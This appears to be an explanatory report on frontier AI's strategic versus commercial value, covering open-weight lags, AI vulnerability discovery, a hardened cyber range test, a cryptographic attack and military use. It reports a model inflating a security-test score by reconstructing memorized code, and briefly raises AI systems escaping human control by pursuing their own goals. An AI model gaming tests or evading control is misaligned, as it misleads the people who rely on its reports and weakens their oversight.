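# The strategic value of frontier AI and the commercial value of consumer products

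## Strategic value, commercial value and who receives each

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most people encounter these models through consumer products, which are services that individuals use for themselves, such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Governments, armed forces and scientists are interested in them for other reasons. A model that writes good software can often find ways to break into software, and one that reasons well about chemistry or mathematics may speed up research. Companies therefore sell on the open market a technology that defence ministries also include in their plans, and people disagree about whether its commercial or strategic value matters more.

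### How developers make, run and sell a model

A model of this kind is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The developer starts with random weights and has the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in passages of existing text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right tokens more probable. Later stages of training reward answers that people rate highly or that a computer can check, such as code that works. Training takes many specialised chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026) that Astra was the company's first model trained on more than 100,000 of them.

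Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. The developer pays for training once per model, but each request adds to the cost of inference. Research compute is the computing power used for experiments and training. It competes with inference because many of the same chips can do either job.

Developers mostly sell inference. An individual pays a monthly subscription or uses a free version that advertising may fund. A company buys accounts for its staff, or connects its own software to the model and pays by the token. In each case the weights stay on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot charge for each use or stop uses it dislikes. Releasing the weights can still make business sense. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, the Chinese company Alibaba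 opened its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud service, and DeepSeek opened its own models to attract research talent.

Selling access to a model also gives rivals some help in catching up, because anyone with access can collect the model's outputs and train another, usually weaker, model on them. This technique is called distillation.

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, cites analyses suggesting that current models probably lose money once the costs of research, training and inference are counted. The paper adds that a model has only a short time to earn money, because within a few months of a best-in-class release there is usually a better closed model and a free open-weight model that performs about as well as the original.

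### Value that depends on being ahead

The strategic value of a capability is what it adds to the military, geopolitical or scientific power of whoever holds it. Its commercial value is the revenue a developer can earn from it. A capability can have a lot of both, but competition affects them differently, and much of the dispute is about that difference.

Power is largely relative. Suppose one country's intelligence service has a model that can find a way into another country's networks, and the other country has nothing like it. If the second country then gets an equally good model, it can find and close the same holes. The first country's advantage shrinks, even though its own model works as well as before, because it has lost its lead. A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of another. By contrast, a chatbot that someone pays for to help with letters is just as useful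 to them after a competitor releases a better one.

Gertz and Kilcrease distinguish "frontier AI" from "powerful AI." Frontier AI is a relative term, because some model is always the most capable one. Powerful AI is AI capable enough to matter for national security, whether or not anyone else has gone further. For example, a criminal with last year's best model may still be dangerous to a hospital with old software.

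Strategic value tends to be relative and commercial value absolute, but there are exceptions on both sides. A mathematical proof is as true for the people who read it as for those who found it, so part of scientific value is absolute, although the credit or a patent may still go to whoever was first. Commercial value is partly relative, since a developer with no edge over a free alternative will find it hard to keep its prices up.

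Still, a product can do well without being the best. Aspen Digital, the technology policy arm of the Aspen Institute, writes that a majority of AI production tokens now go through open-weight models, which generally trail the best closed ones. Open-weight tokens tend to be cheap, so their share of spending could be much smaller. Brockman made a related point about his own company's main product, telling Stratechery that people who use chat to replace a search engine do not clearly benefit from more intelligent models.

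### Who ends up with the value

Revenue measures only the value that a developer captures through payment, and the rest goes to other people. In a hypothetical example, a software company would pay up to $1,000 for a security check, inference costs the developer $50, and competition holds the price at $80. The check creates $950 of value, of which the developer captures $30 and the customer $920. If a hospital runs the same software and becomes safer too, it also benefits, even though it took no part in the sale.

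Some evidence suggests that users get a large share of the value. Gertz and Kilcrease cite research that the price of inference has held fairly steady in recent years while models improved dramatically, so the price for a given quality has dropped steeply. Suppliers have done well too. NVIDIA, which designs most advanced AI chips, had revenue of $130 billion in its 2025 fiscal year and kept 56 percent of it as net profit. A developer can thus create a great deal of value, most of which goes to customers or chipmakers.

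Some of the value is hardly connected to payment. Brockman said that about 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, and he offered this as a measure of how many people it helps. A published scientific result is free to every laboratory that can use it. A state may gain security from a company that loses money every year, and it may gain more if the company sells less. Palladium, a political magazine, has sketched such an arrangement, in which the US government would help finance the training of frontier models and keep access to their full capabilities. Weakened public versions would support a smaller commercial business, and foreign developers would distill what they could from those versions.

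### Finding software flaws, as a product and as a weapon

Anthropic's Mythos models show how one capability can divide in this way. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend. A patch repairs it, and an exploit takes advantage of it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had found many previously unknown vulnerabilities. Instead of releasing the model to the public, the company gave it to a small group of organisations that maintain critical software, under the name Project Glasswing.

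Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how the capability had become a product by August. Business customers use a tool called Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan their own code. The scan returns a list of flaws, each with a category, a severity rating and a suggested fix, and a person has to approve every patch. Customers don't get direct access to the model, which makes it harder to steer Mythos into writing an exploit. Anthropic bills the scan as ordinary token usage, so the price depends on the amount of computing involved and has little to do with how much damage a flaw might have caused. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software. Volunteers often maintain this software and a large part of the economy runs on it, so most of the benefit will go to people who pay Anthropic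 nothing.

The US government can use the same skill on its own systems. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported for the Associated Press that, according to an anonymous official, Mythos had identified flaws in highly secure government computers within hours during a test with intelligence agencies. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit the flaws in that time. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a hearing, that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official's account is safer to rely on, since Warner was relaying what he said the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him.

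Then there is attack. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers inside the agency. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* notes that the newspaper's sources did not know whether those engineers were helping with live operations. They did expect the model to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. (The Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, was at that time in court with Anthropic, having labelled it a supply chain risk.)

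Selling frontier AI to repair software flaws partly conflicts with using it to exploit them. An unknown flaw is useful to an attacker only until somebody repairs it, and every patch that a Claude Security customer publishes may fix a flaw that a domestic or foreign intelligence agency was counting on. Rivals' progress also reduces the attacker's advantage. Aspen Digital writes that a researcher has already used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to discover new vulnerabilities. Neither the patches nor rivals' progress hurts the paying customer, because a repaired program stays repaired however many other people learn to find the flaw.

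### The four markets

Gertz and Kilcrease sort the ways AI companies can make money into four markets, including consumers, businesses and governments. In the consumer market, companies earn money from small subscriptions, targeted advertising, commissions on shopping links or the sale of data, and they try to maximise the number of users and the time users spend. Businesses (the "enterprise" market) pay higher prices for more tailored products, at present mostly to make programmers more productive and to automate back-office work. Governments buy many of the same things as businesses, but they also command soldiers and police, so a mistake can be lethal and the products can be used to exert force.

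Unlike the other cases, a developer's own use of its model involves no customer. Developers already use their models to write code for the next ones, and Meta or Google can use a model to target advertisements better. Gertz and Kilcrease imagine a company whose model is good at picking stocks, and which makes the trades itself instead of selling access. DeepSeek has a similar history, having begun as a side project of a quantitative trading firm. Internal deployment also matters strategically, because a model that speeds up research could widen its owner's lead without ever being sold.

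The choice between "strategic" and "consumer" leaves out business customers, whom people inside the industry generally expect to become the largest source of revenue. It also leaves out companies that sell mainly to other companies, such as the Chinese developer Zhipu, which gets over 60 percent of its revenue from enterprise deployment, according to The Cipher Brief. Claude Security, a business product, has more to do with national security than a chatbot subscription does. Low earnings from consumer chatbots would therefore not show that frontier AI has little commercial value.

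Even the boundary between consumers and businesses may not last. Brockman expects the two words to "smush together" as chatbots turn into agents that people will want both at home and at work. Agents are programs that carry out tasks such as booking tickets or preparing a document.

### The two positions

Those who put strategic value first see a frontier model as a source of national power and chatbot sales as a by-product. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI "no ordinary consumer product" and regards new releases as national security events. A retired US general, in a commentary for Fortune (2026), describes AI as "a decisive element of military power". Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, observes that governments increasingly treat frontier models as strategic assets. On this view, a model's skill at finding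 flaws, designing weapons or doing science helps with almost everything a state does to protect itself. Because models also help to build their successors, a small lead may grow, in the extreme case into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. A company that falls behind can win back its market, but a state that falls behind is exposed and may not get a second chance to restore the balance of power. If chatbot revenue never covers the research, a government that understands the stakes can fund it.

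The other position starts from the claim that models quickly become interchangeable. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, the interviewer asked whether a site with a billion daily users or the state-of-the-art model would be worth more in five years. Altman chose the site. He compared AI to the transistor, which spread cheaply into everything and gave no one a lasting edge on its own, and he expected most models "except the very, very leading edge" to become commodities fairly soon. A rival can match a model in months, but the habits of a billion people are much harder to copy, as is a personal assistant that has learned about its user over years and that the user can sign in with on other services. The income from those people also pays for research, so a developer with a great product can afford to return to the frontier after falling behind, while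 a developer with only a great model has to raise money again for each new one. Eighteen months later, Brockman still called OpenAI's billion users an investment, which he expects to pay off as ordinary people learn to hand whole tasks to AI.

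## The argument that a lead in AI becomes military and geopolitical power

People who put strategic value first usually have a particular sequence of events in mind. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call it the "dominance doctrine" and trace it through the writings of its supporters. In outline it has four steps:

1. A developer, and through it a country, gets ahead in AI.
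2. The lead speeds up weapons research, cyber operations or AI research itself.
3. The gains arrive before rivals catch up.
4. The leader makes its advantage last.

A country that got through all four would have a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as enough superiority, technological or otherwise, for "complete world domination". The argument can still matter if a country falls short of that, since it could win a war with a temporary advantage.

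*Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, is an early popular statement of this argument. Aschenbrenner argued that once AI can improve itself quickly, a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. He thought the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons, partly because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He advised the United States to get ahead and, once China could see that the United States would win, offer to leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits in return for limits on the spread of the technology.

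Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, make a less sweeping case. In their *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a sudden war-winning weapon is only one of the five problems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent people at every kind of thinking. Amadori and colleagues draw on both works to list possible weapons of this kind, including bioweapons, large coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy.

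In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang share much of Aschenbrenner's view. They compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all thinking, to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But they expect rivals to foresee this and sabotage any project that gets close. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to race, whereas they want the major powers to deter one another from seeking sole possession.

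### How far ahead the leaders are

Outsiders can't compare the secret AI programmes of rival states. The closest public measure is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. The best closed models come from American companies and the best open-weight model is Chinese, so the lag is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries in AI. It is also a guide to how long a new capability takes to reach criminals and states that can't build frontier models.

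Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each major open-weight release, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The lag at release is the time from that day to the day the weights became public. It then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

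*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses an index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, to average the lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made a similar comparison for cyber skills alone in October. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports the results of its own cyber tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

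Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, based its estimate on the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes the estimate and notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models.

| Source | Skill | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, best overall) | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
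| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Overall | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Length of task | Best models | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (Chinese) | 4–7 months |

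The overall lag has been fairly steady. Epoch's estimate was three months for October 2025 and four months for 2026. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag has shrunk from between six and ten months through most of 2025. Lags also vary by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

These figures measure how long past leads lasted. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached, but Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 368. Nobody knows how long an open-weight model will take to reach 368. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lead longer than the measured one.

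### Why different tests give different lags

Anyone can read a public benchmark, so its questions, and sometimes its answers, get into the text that developers train on. Developers also tend to train their models on the kinds of task that well-known benchmarks contain. Only the tester has the questions in a private benchmark. If developers of open-weight models rely more heavily on public tests, their models will look closer to the frontier on those tests than on private ones.

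Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, fits this pattern. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, it scored close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them in AISI's cyber test and in mathematics. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practical work, and estimated that it was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

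Memorized code can inflate a model's score on a security test, even when nobody intends it to. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an experiment by the security company Irregular, which planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs examined. A model that has memorized the original file only has to find what has changed. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so the measured lag between open-weight and closed models is too short only if open-weight models benefit more from memorization.

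Private tests can underrate Chinese open-weight models, because testers who want to protect their questions often run these models through outside hosting companies, whose set-up may be faulty.

Closed models do not always do better on new questions, either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the security firm A Security built new web applications with planted flaws, which no model could have trained on. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, found 93 percent of the flaws in every run and beat all five closed models. But the test included no Anthropic model, and each model only had to follow up prepared leads inside A Security's own system. The result is stronger evidence that open-weight models are good enough for this kind of hacking than that they have caught up with closed models.

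CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Epoch differ on whether cyber is where open-weight models trail most. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to a closed model from December 2025 but similar in cyber to one from February 2026. That makes its cyber lag about two months shorter than its overall lag, whereas in Epoch's figures for 2026 the cyber lag is longer.

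### What a better model speeds up

The claim that a lead in AI speeds up military work is best supported in cyber operations, because these models are best at writing software. The claim is more speculative for weapons research. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, make it in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*.

One way to estimate how much AI speeds up research is to compare its results with what an analyst ten or fifteen years ago would have predicted from the rate of progress at the time. For the hardest proteins, that analyst would not have expected AlphaFold's accuracy in predicting a protein's shape until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation, a speed-up that better hardware alone would not have delivered until 2045. Weapons designers use similar simulations.

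The most interesting argument from Generous and colleagues is that AI may make long-shot research affordable. For example, a faster way to factor large numbers would break much of today's encryption. A team of half a dozen mathematicians might produce one long-shot idea a year for finding one, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. AI agents can generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Even if each idea has only a tiny chance of working, the search may be worth running, provided that checking an answer costs little. Generous and colleagues put the design of shaped charges (explosives that focus their blast) and new ways of identifying undersea vehicles in the same class. They advise the United States to run such searches itself on a large scale, since it can't otherwise know what a rival might find.

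AlphaFold and the weather model are specialised systems, though, not general-purpose frontier models. As of November 2025, the Los Alamos paper reported no known AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority, but it adds that other countries would keep such a breakthrough secret.

### A six-month lead, spent on software and on submarines

The value of a lead in AI depends heavily on how long it takes to put a gain to use. Suppose country A gets a powerful new model six months before country B gets an equal one.

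A uses its model to break into B's software, which can be very quick. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each, working backwards from security fixes that Mozilla had published but that had not yet reached users. If A needs two weeks to prepare its attacks, it has about five and a half months in which B can't find the same holes with a model of its own. In that time, A can copy a lot of files and leave hidden ways back in that may survive after B repairs the original flaw.

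Now suppose A also uses its model to design a better submarine. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, which is 132 months. At that pace, A's first boat is ready in month 132 and B's in month 138. A is still six months ahead, but after such a long build, having one boat six months early is not much of an advantage. B has had a decade to watch the construction, and it can look for countermeasures with far better models than the one A used for the design.

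Gains that need little new hardware, such as a program that picks out submarines in data from existing sensors, fall between these cases. Here slow construction would help the attacker, because a defender could learn of a weakness long before it could repair it. Generous and colleagues note that even modest modifications to warheads typically take a decade. For a short lead, whether AI can find such a method matters more than whether it can design a better submarine.

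Aschenbrenner replies that AI would shorten construction too, through robot factories. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are sceptical, at least for the short term, because robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. They cite Ding and Dafoe's view, drawn from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

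A short lead can also help defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later. Anthropic competes with GLM's maker, Zhipu, and has an interest in presenting its limited release of Mythos as a success. Finding flaws is also only part of the work, because fixes have to reach users. In the Firefox test, the attacks worked because users didn't yet have fixes that already existed.

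### How rivals catch up

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the idea that a lead in AI lasts. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues against governments dropping safety rules to win the AI race. Dropping them makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a gap that rivals can't quickly close, a premise he calls the durable lead assumption.

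He counters it with the record of 2024. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. At the time, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and more than ten times as much private investment.

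The MMLU figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because two models near full marks will score almost the same however much they differ on harder problems. Time lags are a fairer measure, and they have not shrunk to zero. Still, Abiri's broader conclusion that advantages last months rather than decades is consistent with later measurements.

He argues that rivals catch up because researchers take their know-how to new employers, companies publish models and methods, and training becomes cheaper. DeepSeek reportedly matched an OpenAI model after spending about $6 million on training, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, although its total development costs were probably much higher.

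Distillation shortens a lead more directly. A follower that trains on the leader's outputs avoids some of the expensive search for what a good answer looks like, though it still needs chips, engineers and a strong model to start from. Thezvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but was far from the only cause, since Kimi K3 was also the largest open-weight model so far. The Decoder suggests the model's weakness in cyber and mathematics could be a sign of distillation.

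A developer can prevent distillation by keeping its best model private and giving up the sales, but a spy could still copy the weights and remove much of the lead at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose highest level would keep out a determined, well-funded state. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of work would probably not get them to four or five.

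However, stolen or downloaded weights are of limited use without chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's setup for running Kimi K3 calls for 64 or more AI chips, which puts the model out of reach for most people who could download it. States have more resources, but the United States has a large advantage in computing power. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10 percent to China. Even when two countries have the same model, one has an advantage if it can run several times as many copies.

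### How large a lead would have to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that very advanced AI could overpower a country that had only today's systems, but they doubt that a slight lead would be enough to dominate a rival. They describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. Supporters of racing seem to assume that at some level the leader can dominate everyone below, including a rival one level down. Dominance may instead require a very long lead, such as level 30 against level 15. A lead that long is hard to get, because catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, and simply adding more computing power and data brings diminishing returns.

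The main reply, set out by Amadori and colleagues, is that AI could start to do the research. Once AI systems can do most AI research, the speed of progress depends on how good those systems are, so whoever has the best ones moves fastest and the gap keeps growing. Shortages of chips or energy might not stop this, since AI could help design better chips.

The lags in the table can't rule this out, because a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability widens. Suppose a leader's AI doubles in capability in six months, each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, and a follower goes through the same stages six months later. After six months the leader's AI is twice as capable as the follower's. After about two years the leader has doubled seven times and the follower four, so the leader's AI is eight times as capable. If every doubling took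 six months, the ratio would stay at two. Thezvi made a similar point about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, at a time when each month brought more progress.

So far there is little public sign of a runaway lead. In a pitch to investors quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would "be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Yet in November 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models, which would mean that the gap is closing. But a lead from automated research would appear inside the companies first, so these measurements, which all start from a closed model's public release, could miss it.

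Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object that, even if AI progress does explode, a decisive strategic advantage requires a person or government to control the AI. Very fast progress makes it more likely that nobody does, either because the systems pursue their own goals or because people gradually hand decisions over to them. The country that won the race might then have no advantage.

### Sabotage and the choice to race

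A rival that expects to lose could sabotage a data centre or, in the extreme case, bomb it, instead of trying to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think nobody can currently prevent either kind of attack by a well-resourced state. The more convincing the argument that a lead in AI gives a decisive advantage, the stronger the incentive to attack before anyone gets one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to turn that threat into a stable arrangement, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each power would know that the others would disable any project aimed at superintelligence, so none would try. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some merit in this as a way to buy time but doubt that it could last. Better chips and algorithms would eventually make huge, easily targeted data centres unnecessary. If companies became very good at stopping cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missiles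 would be left to enforce the arrangement, and a government might fire them at a data centre because it was wrong about what was inside.

They also model the decision to race as a game between two countries. The payoffs are made up, and only their order matters. The middle column shows the view they oppose, and the last column shows their revision.

| What the countries do | Case for racing | After the revision |
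|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races, the other holds back | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the original version, a country does better by racing no matter what its rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The revision lowers the payoff when both race, because haste raises the risk of war and of losing control of AI. It also lowers the payoff for racing alone, because a decisive advantage is less certain, so a country gains nothing by racing when its rival holds back.

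Even on the revised numbers, racing is never worse than holding back, and against a rival that races it is better, by 1 to 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion therefore rests heavily on the claim that a country's choice changes what its rival does. They argue that racing persuades the rival that it has to race too, while holding back leaves room for agreements and deterrence. This gives no strong reason to hold back to someone who thinks China or the United States will race regardless, and they decline to say what a country should do if it were certain of that.

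They do not think it is certain, and in 2025 they doubted that a race was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. A state that expected a small lead to bring world domination would be unlikely to let its companies publish the models that gave it that lead. Chinese companies were still publishing the weights of their best models in November 2026, although a company that is behind gives up less by publishing than the leader would.

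## What armed forces and security agencies get from frontier models, and what they pay

Most of the argument for strategic value concerns models that do not exist yet. Armed forces and security agencies already use current models but keep most of that work secret. Outsiders know about it from press reports, evidence in lawsuits and the few tests that companies and government institutes have published.

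### Claude in classified systems and in the Iran war

The Pentagon's use of Anthropic's Claude is the best-documented military use of a frontier model. The US military was running Claude in classified systems before its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that draws on Al Jazeera and Reuters. On such systems, a model can work with intelligence that staff may not put on the open internet. The military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

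The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the data company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The count measures how fast the strikes were, not how accurate, and some of the speed presumably came from older software, since the Pentagon started Maven in 2017, years before models like Claude were available.

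One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its own findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web). A language model could summarise reports for an analyst or help rank a list of targets, and its share of the responsibility would be very different in the two cases. If Anthropic cannot see what its model does on a classified network, only the Pentagon can establish what Claude did.

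### Breaking into a hardened network

Cyber operations are easier to measure, because a tester can build a network and see whether a model gets in. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder test from December, with stronger security and no way in planted by its designers.

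The network belongs to a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists some of its defences, including separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated protection on individual machines. AISI gave each model a connection to the network but no login credentials, and told it only to gain administrative control of the research section. The models that succeeded formed and tested hypotheses about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools.

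Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs.

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short one further run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs is a small sample, and a model with a 78 percent success rate would still succeed in all twelve about 5 percent of the time. But the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

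The simulation had no security staff watching for intruders and no AI system responding to them. In a real company, defenders would have 15 hours to notice a model that spent that long probing the network, and a single alarm can be enough for them to disconnect the machine it is working from. The test can't show how often that would happen, or whether a model could avoid detection and still succeed. Those questions matter most to an intelligence agency that wants to stay inside a network for months, and less to an attacker who only wants to do damage before anyone reacts.

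A setup error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so they started closer to the position of an intruder who already has a foothold than AISI had intended. AISI switched off the safeguards that would normally restrict such work, and had to disable one Windows security feature that ran poorly in the simulation. The network was small and used no cloud services, which most real organisations rely on.

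AISI thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He expects open-weight models to have comparable skills during 2027, so a state that has this capability today may not be the only one for long.

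### A weakness in a new signature scheme

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for verifying who sent a message or software update. Its designers built it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use, and entered it in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage costs, with guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

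HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid could use it to attack the scheme. They did not know whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently in HAWK's lattice, but Mythos found one. The new attack recovers the secret key of the smallest version of HAWK in about 2³⁸ steps, 67 million times fewer than the roughly 2⁶⁴ that cryptographers had thought it would take.

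Larger keys are still impractical to attack. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which removes much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it from the competition. One of them described the scheme as weakened but not completely broken, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no one could use the attack to forge a real signature. The attack was useful as protection because it came before NIST could adopt the scheme. A government that had found the flaw on its own could have kept quiet and hoped that its rivals would adopt HAWK. Anthropic instead told the designers in June and published the attack in July, after sharing advance copies with the US government.

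The attack on HAWK also fits the Los Alamos argument that AI makes long-shot research worthwhile if the answers are easy to check, because Anthropic could test the attack by running it. Mythos also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model found the improvement in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to verify it because nobody could run the attack in practice.

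More serious findings may have followed. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), published in The Record, reports that on 2 December the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting cryptographic systems already in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. According to the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said the warning was not about the theoretical results Anthropic had published that week. The official would not name the companies, and it is unclear how significant the weaknesses are.

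### What the Pentagon paid

Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full amount that year, it would have been about 4 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion. The Pentagon probably paid less, because $200 million was a ceiling and the designation that ended Anthropic's military contracts came within eight months. The full amount would have been about 0.025 percent of the annual US defence budget, which is more than $800 billion.

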